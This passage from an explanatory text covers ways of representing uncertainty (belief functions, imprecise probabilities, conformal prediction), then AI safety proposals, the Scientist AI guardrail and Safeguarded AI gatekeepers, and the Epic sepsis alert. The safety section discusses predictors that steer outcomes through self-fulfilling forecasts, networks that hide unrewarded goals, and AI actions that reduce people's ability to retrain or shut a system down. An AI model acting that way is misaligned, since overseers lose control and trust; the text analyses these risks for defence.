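When two sources partly contradict each other, some of the products belong to pairs of claims that can't both be true. Dempster's rule discards these products and divides the remaining ones by their sum. The computer scientist Lotfi Zadeh gave an example in which the conflict is severe. One doctor assigns 0.99 to meningitis and 0.01 to a brain tumour. Another assigns 0.99 to concussion and 0.01 to a brain tumour. A tumour is the only diagnosis that both allow, and its product is 0.0001. The rule discards the other 0.9999 and concludes that the patient certainly has a tumour, even though both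 doctors thought this very unlikely.

Bayes' rule gives the same result with likelihoods in these proportions and equal priors, so the problem comes from the zeros the doctors assign and isn't specific to belief functions. If the first doctor is really certain that there is no concussion, and the second that there is no meningitis, only a tumour remains. If we instead allow a 1% chance that each doctor is unreliable, and so move 1% of each doctor's mass to "any of the three", the combined mass on a tumour falls from 1 to about 0.015, while meningitis and concussion get about 0.49 each. A program can also treat the discarded mass as a warning and refuse to combine the opinions when it is large.

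### Subjective logic

Subjective logic, which the computer scientist Audun Jøsang introduced in the 1990s, describes an opinion about a yes/no claim with four numbers: belief b, disbelief d, uncertainty u and a base rate a. The first three add up to 1, like masses on "yes", "no" and "either". The opinion converts to an ordinary probability that the claim is true, b + a × u, where the base rate determines how much of the uncertainty counts toward "yes".

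The usual way to obtain an opinion is to count. With r cases in favour and s against:

b = r / (r + s + 2), d = s / (r + s + 2), u = 2 / (r + s + 2)

Suppose a clinic followed up 10 earlier patients with two positive tests and found that seven had a bacterial infection. The opinion about our patient is then b = 0.583, d = 0.25 and u = 0.167. With a base rate of 0.2, the probability of infection is 0.617. For the coin with 1,000 tosses, u is about 0.002, and for the new coin it is 1.

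This is Bayesian updating in a different notation. When the base rate is one half, the formula for the probability is Laplace's rule of succession. Other base rates split the two imaginary cases unevenly. The probability can be tested for calibration like any other, and the uncertainty reflects the number of cases, which anyone with the records can check.

Errors are more likely when opinions are combined. The operation for merging independent sources adds their counts. This is correct if two clinics have each followed up 10 patients and the groups don't overlap, and u falls to 0.091. If both clinics report the same 10 patients, u still falls to 0.091, although the second report adds no information. The rules for multiplying opinions also only approximate the exact distribution, so the probability is correct but its spread may be wrong.

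### Sets of probabilities

An imprecise probability is a set of ordinary probability distributions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares it to a committee in which each member has a precise opinion. An event's lower and upper probabilities are the lowest and highest values it has across the distributions in the set. When evidence arrives, every distribution is updated by Bayes' rule.

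Suppose we know only that between 10% and 30% of patients like ours have a bacterial infection. The two positive tests multiply the odds by 8 for every prior in this range, so the posterior runs from 0.471 to 0.774. With a deferral loss of 0.30, the threshold for diagnosing a bacterial infection is 0.70, so the diagnosis is justified at the top of the range but not at the bottom. A better estimate of the base rate could therefore change the decision.

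Intervals also arise when we know two probabilities but not how the events are related. If a camera works with probability 0.95 and a radar with probability 0.90, the chance that both work lies between 0.85 and 0.90. Multiplying the two probabilities gives 0.855, which is correct only if the failures are independent.

Intervals can also be calculated from a sample. In *Making decisions with evidential probability and objective Bayesian calibration inductive logics*, Radzvilas, Peden and De Pretis (2023) tested such intervals in a simulated betting game. In each round, a player watches four tosses of a coin of unknown bias, then may bet on heads or tails at a random price or abstain. Some players use confidence intervals, ranges calculated by a method that captures the true frequency in at least a stated share of repeated samples. After three heads in the first four tosses, a 95% interval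 runs from about 0.19 to 0.99. A player who requires an expected profit at every value in that interval will not pay more than about 19 cents for a ticket that returns $1 on heads. The benchmark Bayesian player, who starts with a uniform prior, gives heads a probability of 0.667 and will pay up to about 67 cents. The players who used intervals could match the Bayesian, but only with particular confidence levels and decision rules.

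The choice of decision rule matters because an interval alone may not determine which action to take. The philosopher Adam Elga imagines two bets on a coin of unknown bias, offered one after the other. The first loses 10 on heads and wins 15 on tails, and the second wins 15 on heads and loses 10 on tails. Each has an expected value anywhere from −10 to 15, so refusing either one seems acceptable. But accepting both guarantees a profit of 5. Elga first argued that no rule for imprecise probabilities forbids refusing both bets, then acknowledged that one does. Critics of that rule say it leads to strange choices in other cases.

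### When learning widens the interval

An interval that starts out too wide may never narrow. If our patient's prior runs from 0 to 1, so does the posterior, whatever the tests show, because a member who starts at 0 or 1 stays there. Philosophers call this belief inertia. The statistician Peter Walley accepted it as the proper result of claiming complete ignorance, and recommended priors that stop slightly short of 0 and 1. If the prior ran from 0.01 to 0.99, four rounds of evidence as strong as our two tests would narrow the interval by raising its lower end to 0.976.

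Dilation is stranger, because evidence makes a precise probability imprecise. Suppose we give our patient a third test that never fails but may be wired backwards, in which case "positive" means "viral", and we know nothing about the wiring. Ignoring the earlier tests, the probability of a bacterial infection is exactly 0.2 before the reading. If the reading is positive, a member who is sure that the wiring is right moves to 1 and one who is sure that it is wrong moves to 0, so the probability now runs from 0 to 1. A negative reading has the same effect, with the members' positions reversed.

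We therefore know in advance that our precise 0.2 will widen to the interval from 0 to 1, whatever the reading. The philosopher Roger White used a similar puzzle about a painted coin to argue that imprecise probabilities are defective. He appeals to the principle that our present probability should agree with what we expect it to be later. If we know that we will end with that interval, we should apparently have it already.

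One reply is that each committee member obeys this principle, since each member's expected posterior before the reading is 0.2. The interval is the same after either reading, but the underlying sets differ, because a member who trusts the wiring would say "bacterial" in one case and "viral" in the other. The reading would be decisive if we knew the wiring, and people with different views about the wiring would reasonably end up disagreeing about the patient. This is also a reply to White, who found it odd that a seemingly irrelevant reading should move a belief at all.

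These replies make dilation less paradoxical, but the practical problem remains. A precise agent never expects to make worse decisions by looking at free information, a result that the statistician I. J. Good published in 1967. But a cautious agent with imprecise probabilities might refuse to look at the third test because the reading would leave it unable to act. In *Uncertainty, learning, and the “Problem” of dilation*, Bradley and Steele consider changing the updating rule or allowing only sets that can't dilate. For a machine, the best remedy is often to learn more about the sensor. If we know that the probability that the wiring is right is at least 0.9, the probability of a bacterial infection is between 0.692 and 1 after a positive reading and below 0.03 after a negative one.

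Dilation also shows that an interval can be narrow even when there is little evidence. An interval may also be wide despite plenty of evidence, for example when two reliable witnesses contradict each other.

### Why nobody can score an interval like a probability

We can sometimes show that an interval is wrong. If a program puts the probability of a bacterial infection between 0.47 and 0.77 for many patients, and 90% of them turn out to have one, the interval was too low. But the interval from 0 to 1 never fails this test, so we also want to reward a forecaster for being as precise as its evidence permits.

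Simple ways of scoring intervals don't reward honest reports. If we apply the Brier penalty to whichever end of the interval is closer to the outcome, everyone should announce 0 to 1, which always has a penalty of 0. If we apply it to the farther end, the interval from 0.4 to 0.8 has a penalty of 0.36 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't. Announcing 0.6 alone has penalties of 0.16 and 0.36, so the precise forecast is better in both cases, whatever the forecaster believes.

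In *Forecasting with Imprecise Probabilities* (2011), Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane proposed a version of the Brier score for lower and upper probabilities. In 2012 they proved that no continuous, real-valued scoring rule is strictly proper for such forecasts.

No continuous scoring rule can make every interval forecast worth announcing. A rule gives each forecast two penalties, one if the event happens and one if it doesn't. If two intervals had the same first penalty, the one with the larger second penalty would never do better than the other and would sometimes do worse, so nobody should announce it. If their second penalties were also equal, the scores couldn't distinguish them. Each interval would therefore need its own first penalty. But an interval has two ends that can vary separately, and any continuous rule that turns each pair of ends into a single number must give some pairs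 the same number. Precise forecasts avoid the problem because each is a single probability.

In *Scoring imprecise credences*, Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler use a slightly more general version of the theorem to argue that we can't hold both that accuracy makes degrees of belief rational and that degrees of belief should be imprecise.

In the later paper *Elicitation for sets of probabilities and distributions*, Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues (2025) avoid the theorem by keeping an ordinary proper scoring rule and asking the forecaster which single forecasts it would find acceptable. If it accepts a forecast whenever that forecast is best under at least one probability in its set, the acceptable forecasts are exactly the members of the set. This works even for sets with gaps. But the method requires the whole list of acceptable forecasts, since one scored forecast reveals only one member.

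The forecaster's announcement also depends on its decision rule. A forecaster that minimises its worst-case expected Brier penalty announces 0.5 whenever its interval contains 0.5, so it announces the same number for our patient's interval from 0.471 to 0.774 as for the interval from 0 to 1. Under another strictly proper scoring rule in the paper, this forecaster would announce 0.577 for both intervals.

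In *Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts* (2025), the decision-maker tells the forecaster before the forecast how it will resolve an ambiguous one, for example by averaging the probabilities or by preparing for the worst one. Choosing among such procedures at random, and scoring the forecast accordingly, can make the truthful report the best one. This is consistent with the 2012 theorem, which covers only scoring rules without randomness.

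### A set for forecasts that change the outcome

A system might also report a set when it has plenty of evidence but its answer will affect what happens. Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, imagines a founder who asks an AI system how likely her startup is to succeed. Investors will read the answer, and any of 0.1, 0.8 or 0.9 would become correct if the system announced it. A system that picked one of the three would be choosing the startup's chance of success, and Heitzig wants to remove that choice.

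His rule selects the smallest set that stays correct however its readers narrow it down. For simple questions where higher forecasts raise the chance of success, this set is an interval. One end is the probability if the system gave no answer. The other is the value reached by repeatedly announcing a forecast and replacing it with the probability that results. If the startup would have a 30% chance without an announcement, and repetition leads down to 10%, the system reports 0.1 to 0.3. This interval excludes 0.9, although a forecast of 0.9 would also prove correct. Heitzig offers a variant that includes every such value.

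Checking the report would be very hard because the calculation requires an estimate of how people would react to every possible answer, and they see only one.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and colleagues developed from the late 1990s, returns a set of possible answers instead of a set of probabilities. It comes with a coverage guarantee, a proved lower bound on how often the sets contain the true answer. The standard version for a trained classifier has five steps:

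1. Choose the desired coverage, say 90%, and freeze the classifier.
2. Collect n labelled cases that played no part in training.
3. Give each case a score of 1 minus the probability that the classifier assigned to the true label.
4. Sort the scores and take the one in position 0.90 × (n + 1), rounded up, as the cutoff.
5. For each new case, return every label for which 1 minus its probability is at most the cutoff.

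With 99 calibration cases, the position is 0.90 × 100 = 90. Suppose a classifier distinguishes bacterial, viral and fungal infections, and the 90th smallest score is 0.85. The set for a new patient then contains every label to which the classifier assigns a probability of at least 0.15.

| Patient | Bacterial | Viral | Fungal | Prediction set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.93 | 0.05 | 0.02 | bacterial |
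| B | 0.70 | 0.25 | 0.05 | bacterial, viral |
| C | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | all three |

The proof's only assumption about the data is that the 99 old cases and the new one are exchangeable, meaning that every order of the 100 cases is equally probable. This holds if they all come independently from the same source. If we could compute the new case's score from its true label, that score would be equally likely, barring ties, to have any rank from 1 to 100. The set contains the true label exactly when this rank is 90 or lower, which has a probability of 90/100. Ties can only raise the coverage.

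This argument doesn't require the classifier's probabilities to be calibrated or even sensible. A classifier that gave every label a probability of 1/3 would score 2/3 on every case, so all its sets would contain all three labels. The guarantee would hold, but the size of the sets would show that the classifier had learned nothing. Anyone evaluating a conformal system should therefore ask for the set sizes as well as the coverage.

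### What the 90% refers to

The guarantee is an average over both new cases and the choice of calibration cases. With a particular set of 99 calibration cases, long-run coverage may be above or below 90%, and its standard deviation across such sets is about 3 percentage points. With 999 cases, the standard deviation falls to about 1 point.

As with calibration, average coverage can hide large differences between groups. If 90% of patients are adults with 95% coverage, and 10% are children with 45% coverage, overall coverage is 90%. A hospital can guarantee 90% for children by computing a separate cutoff from children's cases, but it can't do this for every possible patient, because most patients have a combination of features that no earlier patient had. Without further assumptions, the calibration cases place no limit on the classifier's errors for that combination.

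Prediction sets that contain a single answer are often the most important to an automatic system, and they may have lower coverage than the rest. Suppose that of 100 patients, 60 get a single diagnosis and nine of those are wrong, while 40 get several diagnoses and only one of those sets omits the correct one. Coverage is 90%, but a program that acts on single diagnoses and defers the others is wrong in 15% of the cases where it acts. Its designer should measure that error rate directly.

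The proof fails under distribution shift because the new score is no longer equally likely to have any rank. If another hospital's patients are harder to diagnose and 25% of their scores exceed 0.85, coverage there is 75%. If no event differs in probability by more than 0.05 between the old and new sources, coverage falls by at most 5 percentage points. Users rarely know such a bound, so they need some labelled cases from the new hospital to check coverage there.

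A program that receives the true answer after each prediction can widen its sets after a miss and narrow them after a success. If the adjustments are suitably sized, this achieves the desired coverage in the long run, even when the data keep changing. But a program could also achieve 90% coverage by returning every label nine times out of ten and no labels the tenth time. Long-run coverage therefore has the same weakness as calibration, which a forecaster can achieve without knowing anything.

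### Language models and robots

Islam's test of Jev on 1,232 banking messages can be used to work out how conformal prediction would perform with a current commercial model. Jev gave the correct request, out of 77 possible ones, a probability of 0 in about 76 messages, so those messages have the highest possible score, 1. If a bank used all 1,232 messages for calibration and wanted 95% coverage, the cutoff would be the 1,172nd smallest score. Only about 1,156 scores are below 1, so the cutoff would be 1, and every set would contain all 77 requests and be useless. If the bank wanted 93% coverage instead, the cutoff would be the 1,147th smallest score, which is below 1, so the sets would leave out every request to which Jev gave a probability of 0.

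A model that writes free text has no list of options, but a developer can sample several answers and treat those as the options. If none of the samples is right for 12% of questions, no selection from them can reach 90% coverage.

Robot tasks pose a further problem because they involve many decisions. A robot that picks its next action from a list could act when the prediction set contains one action and ask a person otherwise. But if each of five steps has 90% coverage, the guarantee for the entire task may be only 50%, because the five 10% chances of a miss can add up. The designer can instead calibrate on whole tasks, scoring each of 99 practice tasks by its worst step and using the 90th smallest score as the cutoff for every step. All the sets will then contain the right action in at least 90% of new tasks, provided the new tasks are exchangeable with the practice ones.

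## Proposals that rest AI safety on estimated probabilities of harm

A robot can use its uncertainty to decide when to act, for example by asking a person for help when its prediction set contains several actions. Some researchers want to control much more powerful AI systems in a similar way. A second system would estimate how likely each proposed action is to cause serious harm, and block the action if the estimate was too high.

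In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) proposed a second system of this kind, called Scientist AI. They worry about AI agents because an agent can reach almost any goal more easily if it keeps running and gains power. Scientist AI would have no goals of its own. It would consist of a world model, which generates theories to explain data, and an inference machine, which uses those theories to answer questions with probabilities. It could forecast that a swindler will lie without itself lying.

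That proposal contained no equations. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) supplied a formal version, which covers all five things a specification has to fix.

| Item | Scientist AI |
|---|---|
| Event | Any true-or-false statement in ordinary language, mathematics or code |
| Information | A fixed dataset, plus whatever the question supposes |
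| Computation | An approximation to the posterior, by a method still to be chosen |
| Output | A number between 0 and 1, or no prediction |
| Use | Answering questions, and blocking outputs that would raise the risk of harm too much |

### From a source to a released answer

The first stage turns every source into true statements. It records measurements, results of computations and proved theorems as facts. For nearly everything else, it records that somebody made the claim, with the author, place and date. For example, the dataset would state that the Flat Earth Society claimed on its website in 2025 that the Earth is constantly accelerating upwards. An ordinary language model learns to continue a text as its author might, including authors who deceive or want power. Scientist AI would instead treat the text as something to explain.

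The second stage trains a predictor on these records to match a Bayesian posterior over causal models, which are programs that describe how each variable depends on others. The prior favors shorter programs. Training can use any penalty that is zero for the posterior and positive for every other predictor.

The predictor can answer a question directly or by averaging over possible explanations. Suppose a manufacturer says its batteries can't catch fire, and we ask whether a warehouse full of them will burn this year. A component called the Explainer proposes "the manufacturer's claim is true" as a relevant statement. If the predictor assigns that statement a probability of 0.7, and a fire a probability of 0.01 if the statement is true and 0.06 if it is false, the averaged answer is 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.06 = 0.025. If a question involves someone's claim, the Explainer must include the truth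 of that claim among its proposals. The average is less reliable when the predictor's separate answers are inconsistent with each other, as they often are in current models.

The last stage decides whether to release the answer. The designers name a harmful event H, and the predictor estimates its probability if the system releases the answer and if it withholds it. The guardrail withholds the answer if releasing it would raise the log-odds of H by at least a threshold α. With α = 0.5, it would decide as follows:

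| Probability of H if withheld | Probability of H if released | Rise in log-odds | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.69 | withhold |
| 30% | 40% | 0.44 | release |

Using log-odds makes the guardrail sensitive to small risks, but in this example the answer it releases adds 100 times as much probability of harm as the one it withholds. A designer who wanted to cap the absolute increase would need a second limit. The rule also assumes that withholding an answer is the cautious choice, and Bengio and colleagues say that situations where withholding an answer is risky need a separate analysis.

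They leave the choice of H to the designers. One example they give is that the system has taken actions that "meaningfully reduce" people's ability to inspect, retrain or shut it down. This would fail the clairvoyance test, because a clairvoyant would have to ask what counts as meaningful. They answer that the predictor should spread its probability over the possible readings. If it gives 60% probability to a reading under which the risk is 1% and 40% to a reading under which the risk is 10%, it should report a risk of 4.6%.

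### The argument for accuracy

Bengio and colleagues argue in four steps that the predictor's answers would be accurate:

1. The dataset contains only true statements, since a false claim goes in as the true statement that someone made it.
2. The best explanations of what people say usually involve facts about the world. If a compound is poisonous, that one fact explains accident reports, warning labels and scientific papers in many languages.
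3. With enough computation, the predictor approaches the posterior.
4. Confident errors therefore become very rare.

Step 1 depends on software to sort and label an enormous number of documents. The 2026 paper gives requirements for this software but no algorithm. Existing language models were trained on unlabelled text, so developers would have to train the predictor from scratch. They could, however, run comparative experiments on an existing model.

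Bengio and colleagues argue that everyone can agree on who said what. This is their reply to a possible objection that step 1 requires a view on whether contested claims, such as "torture is wrong", can be true at all. They therefore don't promise convergence to the truth about morals.

The more serious objection is to step 2. Outside mathematics and measurement, almost all the data are claims, so the predictor rarely sees a statement labelled as fact and may not learn what "this is true" means. The reply is that the Explainer's proposals train it on such statements, and that one underlying fact is a shorter explanation than a separate cause for every report. But "this is what most people believe" can also be a short explanation of many reports, which is the problem Herrmann and Levinstein raised for probes. Bengio and colleagues call step 2 an empirical premise and suggest testing it with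 paraphrases, translations and pairs of questions that differ only in whether they ask about a fact or a claim.

Step 3 is an assumption about training. Even approximating a posterior is NP-hard in general, so nobody can promise that the necessary computation is feasible. The proposal deals with approximation error by using wide safety margins and withholding answers when uncertainty is large.

In step 4, at a tolerance of 10%, the predictor fails on a question if it assigns a probability above 95% to something whose posterior probability is below 90%, or a probability below 5% to something whose posterior is above 10%. Bengio and colleagues prove that the share of questions on which it fails shrinks to zero. The proof is short because it assumes that the predictor converges to the posterior on nearly all the questions that users ask. Even if this assumption holds, the predictor may be overconfident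 on rare questions, and questions about unprecedented disasters are likely to be rare.

### The argument for safety

During training, the predictor passes through many imperfect versions, so an argument that it will eventually be accurate isn't enough. Bengio and colleagues also want to show that training is unlikely to produce a dangerous version at any point. They call a predictor dangerous if using it behind the guardrail would raise the log-odds of H by more than a chosen limit over the whole period of use, compared with a system that never answers. The argument has three premises:

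1. Serious harm requires many errors that fit together, because the guardrail has to misjudge one step after another.
2. Among predictors with about the same training penalty, only a tiny share make such errors. R is the largest share in any such group when the network's weights are random, as they are before training.
3. Training doesn't single out the dangerous predictors. C is the largest factor by which it raises their share within a group.

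The theorem states that at every step of training, the probability of having a dangerous predictor is at most C × R. This holds because training can raise the dangerous share of any group to at most C × R, and the overall probability is a weighted average of the groups' shares. If C is 1,000, the bound is one in a million when R is one in a billion, but when R is one in a thousand the bound is 1, which is uninformative because no probability exceeds 1. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can directly compute C or R in practice, so the case for a real system's safety depends on their informal reasons for thinking C × R is small.

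For R, they imagine a guardrail on a mental-health chatbot that causes severe harm only if it misjudges 100 conversational turns with each of 100 users. If each error had a probability of 1% and the errors were independent, the probability of all 10,000 would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. They stress that the theorem doesn't assume independence, but this figure depends on it. If a single misconception, such as the belief that flattery is harmless, caused every error, the probability of all 10,000 could be as high as 1%. Shared misconceptions are a realistic possibility, since Zou and Liu found strongly correlated errors in language models.

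The main reason for C is that training never uses the consequences of the predictor's answers. The rule forbids developers to reward a version, or choose it over another, because of what happened after its release. This answers the objection that a system trained to predict well will learn to make the world more predictable. In practice the rule would be hard to follow, because a company that kept the versions its customers liked would be selecting them by their consequences.

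Another objection is that a network might by chance develop a goal that nobody rewarded and hide it. Bengio and colleagues reply that such a network would still have to make coordinated errors, which are rare according to premise 2. They also expect the Explainer to expose some hidden reasoning because it must write its intermediate statements in language people can read. They concede that the network might hold beliefs that never appear in those statements.

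Researchers could refute a claimed value of R by training many networks and searching for dangerous ones among those with similar penalties, but finding none would not prove the claim.

Readers who doubt premise 3 can use a simpler result. If the predictor converges to the posterior, and using the posterior behind the guardrail would be safe, the system is safe in the limit. But limiting the risk of each answer doesn't guarantee the second condition. Suppose α is 0.05 and each answer raises the log-odds of H by 0.01, so the guardrail releases all of them. If the increases add up, 500 answers will raise the probability of H from 0.1% to about 13%.

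### Safe relative to what the data show

The definition of a dangerous predictor uses the posterior's probability of harm, not the true one. Suppose a new solvent is deadly but nothing in the dataset suggests this. The posterior might assign a recipe for it a 0.1% chance of causing deaths when the real chance is 30%. A predictor that released the recipe would not count as dangerous, and the theorem would still hold. Bengio and colleagues say the theorem does not cover errors caused by too little data or computation, deliberate misuse, hostile inputs, or agents built around the predictor.

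The posterior also depends on the prior. The proposal calls for a broad, neutral prior and suggests favouring short descriptions. But the length of a description depends on the language chosen, as it does for Solomonoff's prior. A prior that is neutral in the required sense may therefore not exist, although with a large dataset the choice of prior would matter less for most questions.

### Forecasts that change what they forecast

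Any public estimate of the probability of harm can change that probability. Suppose a system forecasts whether a bank will fail. If the system announces a probability of failure below 50%, savers stay calm and the bank fails with probability 10%. If it announces 50% or more, savers rush to withdraw their money and the bank fails with probability 95%. If it makes no announcement, the bank fails with probability 20%.

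| Announced probability | Probability of failure afterwards | Expected Brier penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 0.0900 |
| 20% | 10% | 0.1000 |
| 95% | 95% | 0.0475 |

Two answers, 10% and 95%, are self-consistent, meaning that each would still be right after it was announced. A system that learned to minimise its penalty on real outcomes would announce 95% and ruin the bank, and its record would still be perfectly calibrated.

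In 2025, Bengio and colleagues suggested having the system make its prediction about an imagined world in which it doesn't exist or has no effect. The system would then answer 20%. Heitzig objects that this is the wrong world to predict, because the person who asked will read the answer. Once savers hear 20%, the correct figure is 10%.

The 2026 version treats an announcement as an action whose effects the predictor must be able to forecast. The predictor gives the bank a 95% chance of failing if the system announces 95%, and a 10% chance if it announces 10%. The surrounding program, not the predictor, selects which figure to announce. It looks for a self-consistent figure, meaning one that matches the predictor's forecast of what happens if that figure is announced. If there are several, it follows a written rule that people can audit, such as preferring the one with the lowest risk of harm,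 which here would be 10%.

Sometimes no figure is self-consistent. If drivers stay at home whenever the announced chance of a traffic jam is 50% or more, the actual chance might be 10% after a forecast of at least 50% and 80% after a lower one. The program then chooses the forecast closest to the chance that would result from announcing it. Here that is just under 50%, which would be wrong by about 30 percentage points.

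Bengio and colleagues use a marker on a number line to make "training that ignores consequences" precise. At each step, the marker moves right with the probability that the system announces, as long as this is between 1/4 and 3/4. A system could drive the marker to 10 by announcing 3/4 whenever it is to the left of 10 and 1/4 whenever it is to the right, and all these forecasts would be correct. But left and right are mirror images in this setup, and the exact posterior treats them alike. If a predictor with the same symmetry makes the marker likely to move right at position 4, it must make it equally likely to move left at −4, so it can't drive the marker to 10 from both sides. It could still drive the marker to 0, which is its own mirror image.

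This symmetry has to hold only for the training process, not for every predictor that appears during training. A symmetric process might produce predictors that steer to 10 as often as ones that steer to −10. Training that ignores consequences therefore lacks one reason to favour a particular destination, but the argument still depends on steering of any kind being rare.

Heitzig wants to remove the surrounding program's choice as well, by having the system report a set of probabilities. In the bank example, his rule starts from the 20% probability that holds if the system says nothing. Announcing 20% would lower the probability to 10%, and announcing 10% would keep it there, so the system reports a range of 10% to 20%. This assumes that savers react to a range as they would to the figures inside it. Nobody has to decide whether the bank should survive, but the range depends on the estimate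 of what would happen if the system said nothing. If that estimate had been 60%, the range would have been 60% to 95%.

He presents the rule as an addition to Scientist AI, and notes that it fits imperfectly because the surrounding program is meant to produce a single figure. A range could also help the guardrail. If it decided whether to release an answer by the upper end of a range of harm estimates, it could pass ambiguous cases to a person instead of having to release or withhold every answer.

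### Safeguarded AI

Scientist AI averages over many models of the world, most of which nobody will ever read. Safeguarded AI began with the opposite plan, in which people would check one explicit model for each task. ARIA, the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, launched the programme in 2024. Dalrymple (2024), in *Safeguarded AI*, argued that ordinary safety tests give little confidence because they cover a finite number of prompts, while users can combine and question a model in endless ways. He wanted a limit on the probability of harm that holds for every plausible starting condition. An AI "gatekeeper" would provide it in four steps:

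1. AI systems help human experts write a mathematical model of the relevant part of the world, such as an electricity grid, and define what counts as harm in that model. People audit the result.
2. Developers train a controller in a form that is easy to verify.
3. Another AI system searches for a proof that the controller keeps the probability of harm below the limit.
4. A small program, which has itself been through formal verification, checks the proof.

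A wrong proof fails the check, so nobody has to trust the AI that finds the proof, but people do have to trust the model. Suppose that in the model, two power lines each have a 1% chance of failing in a storm, independently of each other. The chance that both fail is then 0.01%. If one falling tree can bring down both, the real chance could be close to 1%, and the proof would still pass. Scientist AI is supposed to give some weight to the possibility of such a tree even if nobody has thought of it, but its weights are much harder to audit than a written model.

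Dalrymple's plan could handle some uncertainty about the model by allowing quantities to have no single probability, much as imprecise probabilities do. He later brought the plan closer to Scientist AI by widening it to include AI systems that estimate conditional probabilities relative to the model, even if their accuracy was guaranteed only in the limit.

Dalrymple has since stopped the search for a team to develop the programme's machine learning. In ARIA's interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), he said that general-purpose models were improving faster than he had expected, and he thought they would soon have many of the necessary abilities anyway. ARIA cancelled the machine-learning part of the programme and moved its £18 million to tools for writing and checking proofs.

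In May 2026 Nora Ammann, the new programme director, set out the revised plan in *Safeguarded AI*. She considers timely international agreement on gatekeepers less likely than before, so the programme, due to end in late 2027, now concentrates on making society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity. HACMS, an earlier American defence programme, is a good precedent for this narrower aim. Its software components with formal proofs of correctness withstood sustained attacks by expert testers on real systems, including a helicopter with a crew.

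A proof that software meets its specification is not an estimate of the probability of harm, but the programme's theoretical work still includes such estimates. One example is an upper limit on the probability of a harmful outcome relative to doing nothing, which is close to the comparison that Scientist AI's guardrail makes. Ammann expects that as AI systems produce more of the proofs, trust will come to depend on the specifications and assumptions, and she is funding tools to help people audit them.

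## Why the properties should be shown before deployment

Scientist AI and Safeguarded AI both call for an argument that a powerful system is safe before it acts. Much more ordinary systems already produce numbers that people rely on, and a similar demand applies to them:

1. People or programs will act on the number.
2. Errors in the number cause harm.
3. Training doesn't ensure that the number is right for the cases the system meets in use.
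4. A single output doesn't reveal the error.
5. So someone should show that the number is good enough for its use before anyone relies on it.

The conclusion also depends on two further assumptions, that people can gather the evidence in advance and that waiting for it does less harm than discovering the errors in use. Most objections concern these two assumptions. The history of a hospital alert is relevant to all four stated premises.

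### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a severe, organ-damaging reaction to an infection, and doctors have to treat it early. In 2018 Epic Systems, a large supplier of hospital software, released a model that scores each patient's risk from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes and alerts staff when the score is high. Hundreds of American hospitals adopted it. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Epic reported that the scores separated patients with sepsis from the rest with an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83.

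Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, checked the model on 38,455 stays at the university's own hospital and found an AUROC of 0.63. With alerts at a score of 6 or more, the results were:

| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| Total | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

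The model missed 67% of the patients with sepsis, and only 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis. Of the 843 patients with sepsis it flagged, only 183 hadn't already received timely antibiotics. Its scores were also poorly calibrated.

The harm is harder to measure. Each hour of delay in treating sepsis is associated with a 4% increase in mortality, so a missed case could be serious if doctors relied on the alert. Doctors who receive thousands of false alerts also learn to ignore the true ones. But the study didn't count deaths caused by the model, so although the second premise is very plausible here, these figures don't prove it.

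The case for the third premise is stronger. Epic identified sepsis in its training data from billing codes, which hospitals use in different ways, and dated its onset from when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The model therefore learned to predict when doctors would recognise sepsis, and antibiotic orders were among its inputs. A score that rises after the doctor prescribes antibiotics can look accurate and still be useless as a warning. Better training on the same labels wouldn't have solved this problem. Karandeep Singh, who co-wrote the study, said Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, because the two sides had defined the onset of sepsis differently.

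Clinicians at the bedside could not have seen the problem from one score, because a false alert looks like a reasonable precaution and a missed case produces no alert to question. Measuring the error rate requires following up thousands of patients, including those the model never flagged. A hospital could not rely on another hospital's results either. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that the model's AUROC in outside tests ranged from 0.47, slightly worse than chance, to 0.83.

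### What changed in the second version

Epic released a new version in 2022 that used a clinical definition of sepsis and was trained on each hospital system's own patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) compared the two versions on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems. The old version had an AUROC of 0.65 to 0.84 and the new one 0.82 to 0.92, in line with the 0.83 to 0.86 that Epic had reported.

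| Health system | AUROC | Score needed to catch 60% of cases | Flagged patients who had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon | 0.85 | 29 | 26% |
| Emory | 0.90 | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 35 | 20% |

These results are much better, but the same score means different things at different hospitals. Michigan's threshold of 14 catches 60% of the cases counted, and Michigan would catch fewer if it used Emory's threshold of 37. The 60% excludes patients who developed sepsis in their first hour, before a blood count was available, because the model isn't reliable for them. They made up 30% of all sepsis cases at Michigan, so the threshold of 14 catches about 42% of the total.

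The researchers collected these data after the hospitals had switched to the new alerts. Running both versions silently would have been a better test, but the hospitals depended on the alerts and couldn't turn them off. Reliance on a system makes it harder to test later, which is a reason to test before deployment that the original argument leaves out. Live alerts can also distort the results. The study counted a patient as septic only if someone had ordered a culture and antibiotics, and an alert may prompt a doctor to order both. Sepsis rates didn't change after the switch, so this effect was probably small.

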